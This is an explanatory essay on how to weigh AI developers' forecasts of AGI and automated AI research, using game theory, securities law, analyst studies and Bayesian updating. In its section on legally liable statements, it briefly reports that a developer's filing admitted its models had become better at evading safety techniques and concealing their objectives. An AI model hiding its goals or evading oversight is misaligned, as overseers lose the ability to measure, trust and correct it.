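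Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term more loosely than Amodei, to mean AI helping to build its successors. The two statements are compatible if AI now does a lot of the work needed to keep up the old pace, or if its effect grew during the autumn. But most listeners would infer very different timelines from "no significant speed-up" and "a major factor". An outsider would need to see how fast similar research goes with and without AI to choose between them.

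### Predictions before 2012

Insiders were forecasting human-level AI long before developers had company shares to sell. For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and there was also little difference between predictions whose dates had already passed and those whose dates were still to come. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence that people tend to predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die.

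Herbert Simon, who had shown that a published election forecast can still be correct, was one of the founders of AI and made bold forecasts about it. In 1957 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem, but chess took 40 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do".

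This history is a good reason to distrust expertise alone as a guide to dates. It is weaker evidence about today's forecasters, who can extrapolate from scaling laws and working systems. At least one insider also didn't keep pushing his forecast back as the years passed. In 2011 Shane Legg wrote that his expected date for human-level AGI was 2028, unchanged from earlier years. His November 2026 forecast of minimal AGI is close to the same date, though minimal AGI may be easier to reach.

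### Which kinds of claim came true

Forecasts about benchmarks and other well-defined problems have mostly been too cautious. Outsiders underestimated AI on all four tests in the 2022 tournament, and even OpenAI's staff didn't expect to solve Navier–Stokes. Insiders forecasting adoption have tended to predict the right direction but get the date wrong, as Amodei did with code.

Forecasts about **jobs** have a worse record. AI did learn to read many kinds of scan, but the number of American radiologists grew after Hinton advised people to stop training them. Forecasts of **general ability** have either failed, like Musk's and Simon's, or remain open to argument because nobody agreed on a test. Each kind has only a few cases, so these are tendencies at best.

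The difference is probably because a developer can raise a benchmark score by improving its model, while eliminating a job depends on other people. Employers have to reorganise the work, customers have to accept the change, and regulators may have to permit it. State of AI Report's record up to its 2024 predictions partly supports this. With half credit for partial successes, its forecasts about research scored 63%, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. But its industry forecasts, which include adoption, scored highest, at 75%. These ten forecasts looked only a year ahead, so they may have been easier to get right than a forecast of change across a whole profession.

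Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, and he applied this to driverless taxis. They provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected that share to be 7.3% in 2027. Mayland had been twice as optimistic as the panel about mathematics, but here he expected only 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and win approval city by city.

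## How to adjust a forecast made by an insider

A pension fund that is thinking of lending money for an OpenAI data centre can't inspect OpenAI's research. It still needs some probability that the company will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and so does a ministry drafting a law on AI. They can work one out in five steps:

1. Decide what kind of statement it is: a prediction, a conditional prediction, a target, a pitch or a warning.
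2. Write a test that the forecast could fail, and name a judge.
3. List what the speaker knows, what the speaker gains if people believe the forecast, and what the speaker controls.
4. Use the record of similar claims to estimate how often the speaker would say this if it were false.
5. Start from a probability that doesn't depend on the claim, and update it.

The test should come before the list of motives, because someone who already distrusts OpenAI will be tempted to write a test the company is bound to fail.

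### From a date to a test

OpenAI first presented its date as a goal. In a June 2026 essay, the date became an "internal belief" about what the company "may have" by then. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* treats that essay as an implicit pitch to investors. In September, OpenAI again called it a goal and reported "strong progress".

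The September claim is the one to assess because it implies that OpenAI is on course, whereas a target can't be false and hardly anything could refute a belief about what "may" happen. One possible test is whether, by 31 March 2028, an AI system at OpenAI completes at least half of a set of research projects that would each take a skilled researcher a month. The system would choose its own experiments, with nobody correcting it along the way, and outside researchers would pick the projects and judge the results. The thresholds of a month and a half of the projects are arbitrary, and another reader could reasonably choose a week and 80%, as long as they choose before the results come in.

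Having outside judges matters more than the exact numbers. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one people could download. When third parties repeat developers' tests, they often get much lower scores.

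OpenAI's measurements of its own agents have a subtler weakness. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each research task had succeeded, and left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 80%.

It also helps to forecast separately whether OpenAI will announce an automated researcher and whether outside judges will agree that it has one. OpenAI decides whether to make the announcement. Someone could consistently give the announcement a 60% chance and the judges' agreement a 20% chance. The rest of this example is about whether the judges will agree.

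### What OpenAI knows, gains and controls

OpenAI knows how its unreleased models perform and how its staff use them. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Udinmwen reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day by November. Those figures measure effort, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much. OpenAI also knows more about the next few months than about 2028, because the models of 2028 don't exist yet.

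OpenAI gains investors and recruits if people believe the forecast date, and it has been preparing to sell shares. For several years it could also have gained by declaring that AGI had arrived. Its early agreements with Microsoft, its largest backer, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also tied AGI to systems being able to earn about $100 billion in profits.

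OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 28 October 2025, the same day as the livestream about the automated researcher. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had AGI. Press reports put the share at about 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, for example, an early verdict would save it about $6 billion a year. Under these terms, OpenAI could no longer end the payments just by announcing AGI, but it still had a financial reason to want AGI declared. The companies have renegotiated more than once, so anyone weighing an OpenAI claim about AGI should check the terms in force when OpenAI made it.

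Contracts like this also show whose agreement would be informative. Microsoft stood to lose income if the panel found that AGI had arrived, so its agreement would have been better evidence than any number of statements from OpenAI.

OpenAI controls its chips, its staff and its definition of success, but not whether a research idea works. That control should therefore raise the odds that OpenAI announces success by more than it raises the odds that outsiders agree.

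### Why a biased speaker is still worth hearing

A forecast can be informative even when the forecaster has a stake in the answer, though many people conclude that they should ignore it. Economists have studied this problem since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models a well-informed speaker who wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. In the model, the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying, and the listener knows about the bias. The speaker can still convey something true, but only in broad categories. The listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

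Suppose, for example, that the public knows only that a milestone is between 0 and 10 years away, with every date equally likely, while the developer knows the exact date. The developer wants the public to expect the milestone one year earlier than it will come. The developer then can't credibly announce an exact date. If the public believed the announced dates, the developer would always subtract a year, the public would learn to add it back, and the developer would subtract more.

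Two vaguer statements do work. The developer says "soon" if the wait is under 7 years and "later" if it is longer. The public expects a wait of 3.5 years, the middle of the range from 0 to 7, when it hears "soon", and 8.5 years when it hears "later". A developer that knows the wait is 9 years would like the public to expect 8, so it honestly says "later", because 8.5 is much closer to 8 than 3.5 is. If the wait is exactly 7 years, the developer would like the public to expect 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5.

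The developer can make five distinguishable statements if its bias is a fifth of a year, and three if its bias is half a year. If the bias is two and a half years or more, nothing it says is informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener with the same interests and nothing to one with directly opposed interests.

Developers probably fall somewhere in between. They benefit from seeming close to AGI, but a date that is too early embarrasses them when it passes and may bring regulation sooner. If they could name any date without penalty, the public would learn little more from "March 2028" than from "soon".

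#### When exaggeration has a price

Exaggerating usually carries some penalty, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models one that grows faster and faster as the claim moves away from the truth. The penalty might come from a later audit, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. Speakers in this model almost always exaggerate, but listeners expect it and make allowances, so on average they aren't fooled. This keeps speakers exaggerating, because listeners would discount an honest claim too. If everyone assumes that developers' forecasts are two years too optimistic, a developer that truthfully says 2030 will leave its audience expecting 2032.

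As the penalty for exaggerating rises, claims move closer to the truth and become more informative. The boldest claims are the least informative, because speakers with quite different private information all make them. A developer that says AGI is months away may therefore tell its audience less than one that says 2030.

In Kartik's model, speakers can also withhold information or be vague. When lying would hurt a speaker badly but silence wouldn't, silence is suspicious, since a speaker with good news would want to share it. An outsider can ask which figures OpenAI could easily have published in support of its date but didn't, such as a success rate that includes the uncertain cases. But developers also keep figures private to protect trade secrets and security.

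### Statements that carry legal liability

Under American securities law, the liability for getting a statement wrong is much greater for some statements than for others. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives a "safe harbor" to forecasts by companies that already file regular public reports. Investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over such a forecast if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false.

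The safe harbor doesn't cover an initial public offering, which is what Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) was for. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in that document without proving intent to deceive. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

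A developer's chief executive therefore takes a smaller legal risk by predicting AGI on a podcast than by putting the same prediction in an S-1. Investors who relied on the podcast could still sue for fraud, but they would have to show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless. An OpenAI executive, interviewed about the company's plans to sell shares, said that at a public company "people are checking your balance sheet" and "the SEC [the US securities regulator] is governing you" (Fortune, 2026). That scrutiny should make accounts and reported sales more reliable, but it does less for forecasts, because those of a public company that files reports can qualify for the safe harbor if they are labelled as forecasts and hedged.

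Liability also distorts what companies write, because they can be sued for leaving out a risk but lose almost nothing by listing an extra one. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A cautious lawyer might have included that warning whether Anthropic's leaders thought the danger was likely or remote, so it is weak evidence of the odds they would give.

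The more specific admissions are better evidence. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Few companies would volunteer that about their main product unless they had seen it happen. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot" so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. If he is right, readers should treat the admissions as a minimum estimate of the danger.

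Also, a company that stops talking about AGI while it prepares to sell shares may simply be following legal advice. When Anthropic first announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, it used a rule that permits only a bare notice, so the announcement gave no price, number of shares or forecast.

OpenAI acknowledged in its September report that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, and that people still set the research priorities. This bears directly on the date it gives for an automated researcher, which would have to do much of that planning. OpenAI had no commercial reason to draw attention to the gap, so this admission deserves more weight than the sentence about "strong progress" a few paragraphs earlier.

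### Corrections from finance and project planning

Banks that help a company sell shares also employ analysts who advise investors on whether to buy them. The accounting researchers Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) compared these analysts with others who covered the same companies but whose employers weren't helping to sell the shares. The conflicted analysts gave more favourable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth, but their forecasts of the next earnings figures were not generally higher. It can take years for anyone to notice that a growth forecast was wrong, but only months for an earnings forecast.

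Investors reacted about equally to a "buy" from an analyst at the lead bank and a "buy" from an independent analyst. But the share price fell further after a "hold" from the lead bank's analyst than after one from an independent analyst, presumably because investors suspected that the conflicted analyst really meant "sell".

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) studied companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after the law allowed analysts to comment, analysts at the bank leading the sale issued about 50% more buy recommendations than analysts elsewhere. A buy recommendation from the lead bank raised the share price by just under 3%, compared with over 4% for one from another firm. Investors allowed for the lead bank's conflict of interest, but not enough. Over the following year, the shares that independent analysts recommended outperformed those that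 lead banks recommended by about 18 percentage points.

These studies suggest trusting a developer's forecast of next quarter's results more than its forecast for 2028, and treating a lukewarm statement from an optimist as bad news. The studies' percentages don't apply to AGI forecasts, though. Michaely and Womack had hundreds of recommendations, market prices for the shares, and independent analysts judging the same companies. AGI forecasts have no market price to check them against, and outsiders can't see most of what a developer sees. OpenAI also partly controls the outcome it forecasts, whereas an analyst doesn't run the company being rated.

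#### Adding a margin for optimism

Planners of railways and roads face a problem closer to OpenAI's, because the people who forecast a project's cost usually want to build it. In 2004 the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI drew up a method for correcting these forecasts for Britain's Department for Transport. They collected finished projects of the same type, called a reference class, and measured how far each had gone over budget. A planner then adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the cost estimate, based on how much risk of an overrun the government will accept.

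| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

An early use was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, estimated to cost £255 million before any uplift. With the rail uplifts, the estimate rose to £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The uplift corrects for both dishonesty and optimism, so nobody had to decide whether the promoters were dishonest or optimistic.

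The same method can adjust OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, which was 29 months away when Altman announced it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events had moved at about 0.75 times the speed of their scenario. At that speed, 29 months become 39, which moves the date to around January 2029. Todd's rule of thumb, that "six months" from a company leader has usually meant six to 18, gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033. OpenAI met its only comparable goal, the research intern, on time by its own measurements, which would mean the date needs no adjustment.

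These factors are far weaker than Flyvbjerg's. His reference class held dozens of finished railways, all built with familiar technology and at a known cost, whereas nobody has finished an automated AI researcher. Forecasts of transport costs also err mostly in one direction, while forecasts of AI have erred in both. And promoters who know that officials will add 40% can quote a lower figure to offset it, as Kartik's exaggerating speakers would.

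### The update

The stretched date is a useful check, but it can't be the starting point for an update because it already relies on OpenAI's announcement, and updating on the announcement would count it twice. The starting probability, or prior, has to come from somewhere else, such as compute trends or the views of people outside the company. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a robust signal and specific timeline predictions as a weak one, which favours starting from the trends.

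Every number in the rest of this example is illustrative. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that OpenAI will pass the outside test by the end of March 2028. The reader thinks OpenAI would report strong progress 90% of the time if it were going to pass, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the claim is if true than if false:

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

A 20% chance equals odds of one to four, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which convert back to a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%. If OpenAI would make the claim only 20% of the time when it was false, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability would be 53%.

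| How often the speaker would say it if false | Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 20% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 60% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% | 82% |

The estimate of the false-claim rate should account for the speaker's motives and record. Someone who announces a breakthrough every year belongs in the top row, and a company that would face lawsuits over a false statement may belong in the bottom one. Bias alone never makes the ratio less than 1, so an eager speaker's claim can be worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the opposite is true.

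A missing claim can matter more than a claim. Under the same figures, if OpenAI would fail to report strong progress 10% of the time when on course and 40% when not, its silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.25. That would lower the probability from 20% to about 6%, a much larger change than the rise to 27%. Conflicted analysts' "hold" recommendations moved prices for a similar reason. OpenAI's softer wording in June might have counted as a partial silence, but it may have come from lawyers, and the company returned to the original goal three months later.

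Other evidence can then adjust the 27%. Suppose there was a 60% chance that agents would be doing so little planning in August 2026 if OpenAI were going to pass, and an 85% chance if it weren't. That lowers the estimate to 21%. In figures OpenAI published in November, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Assuming a 70% chance of such a rise if OpenAI were going to pass, and 45% if it weren't, the estimate rises to 29%. In this example, the announcement moves the estimate no more than two pieces of ordinary evidence about what the agents can do. The result also fits the stretched dates, most of which fall after March 2028.

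The 29% is less precise than it looks. With a prior from 10% to 40% and a combined likelihood ratio from 1.2 to 2, the result ranges from 12% to 57%. People tend to report ranges that are too narrow. The AI researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to 30 questions about AI. On one question, about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges differed so much that at most half could turn out right. The highest scores in some readers' ranges were ones he thought AI had probably already beaten when they answered. A sceptical outsider's prior can therefore be out of date even before an insider makes a forecast.

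### Errors that distort the result

The most serious arithmetical mistake is to count agreement as fresh evidence. Suppose three developers each say that automated research is about two years away, and a reader gives each claim a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Multiplying the three ratios together raises a 20% prior to 96%. But the companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff and compete for the same investors, so once one has announced a date, the others have reason to match it. If a rival would follow with 95% probability when the claim was true and 85% when it was false, the second claim has a ratio of only 1.12. The first claim would raise the probability from 20% to 53%, and the second would raise it only to 56%. Spending that developers' forecasts helped to justify should be discounted for the same reason.

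A second company's claim deserves more weight if the company had a reason to say something else. For example, a developer that has fallen behind might prefer to tell investors that the race will be long. If it instead agrees that its rival is two years from the goal, that is stronger evidence than agreement from another leading developer.

Another problem is that scoring forecasts before their deadlines can inflate an insider's record. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2030 is over. If an insider makes ten such forecasts and three come true in the first year, the record looks like a perfect three out of three, though the final score could be 30%. Counting only the forecasts whose deadlines have passed avoids this but adds another bias, because short deadlines pass first and people who promise quick results are often the boldest. It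 is safer to group forecasts by deadline and leave out those not yet due, even if some have already come true.

A uniform discount, such as doubling every insider's timeline, would have been far too large for mathematics and too small for radiology. Doubling would have turned Hassabis's "year and a half" for a Millennium problem into three years, or early 2028, but OpenAI solved one in September 2026. Insiders can also be too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. In radiology, doubling would have turned Hinton's five years into ten, and ten years later hospitals were still short of radiologists.

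A reader should therefore use a different false-claim rate for each kind of claim. A developer's forecast about a problem whose solution a computer can check deserves a smaller discount than its forecast about jobs. A forecast about an automated AI researcher deserves a discount between the two. OpenAI can build and use such a system without waiting for customers or regulators, but judging research is harder than checking a proof.

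### Asking for two forecasts instead of one

A single date doesn't show what the forecaster assumes about other people's decisions. An outsider can infer those assumptions by also asking for the forecast under two conditions. Suppose OpenAI gave itself a 30% chance of passing the test if its spending on compute rises as planned, and 15% if spending stays flat. If its overall forecast is 27%, it must be assuming an 80% chance of getting the money for the increase, since 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27%. A reader who agrees with OpenAI about the science but thinks it has only a 50% chance of getting the money should use 22.5%.

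Questions about the effect of a law need more careful wording. Suppose OpenAI is asked for the odds of an automated researcher by 2028, with and without a law requiring a 90-day wait between models. Its answers might suggest that the law speeds AI up, because Congress is more likely to pass such a law after a startling advance, and the same advance would make an automated researcher by 2028 more likely. One remedy is to ask for forecasts in two nearly identical cases, where the bill comes to a vote next month and either passes or fails by one vote. The difference between the two forecasts is then mostly due to the law.

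Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, but a developer that made many of them, about different projects and over shorter periods, would still build a track record from those whose conditions were met. OpenAI has said that governments should require it and other companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI in public. That reporting could include conditional forecasts.

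Conditional forecasts matter most to readers whose own decisions affect the result. A student choosing a PhD can use the overall 27%, because their choice won't change when OpenAI succeeds. A lender that would supply most of the new money can't, because the 27% is based on someone probably lending. If it lends because the forecast is high, it is relying on a number that depends on its own decision. It should compare the 30% forecast with the new money to the 15% forecast without it, and decide whether the difference is worth the loan.

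Readers who each have little influence can still affect AI progress together. One student who avoids computer science has no visible effect on AI research, but a newspaper that persuades 50,000 students to avoid it might. Small investors might also have an effect if they all buy after reading the same forecast date. Anyone who publishes an adjusted forecast to a large audience is in a developer's position on a smaller scale, and should work out how readers will respond before settling on a number.
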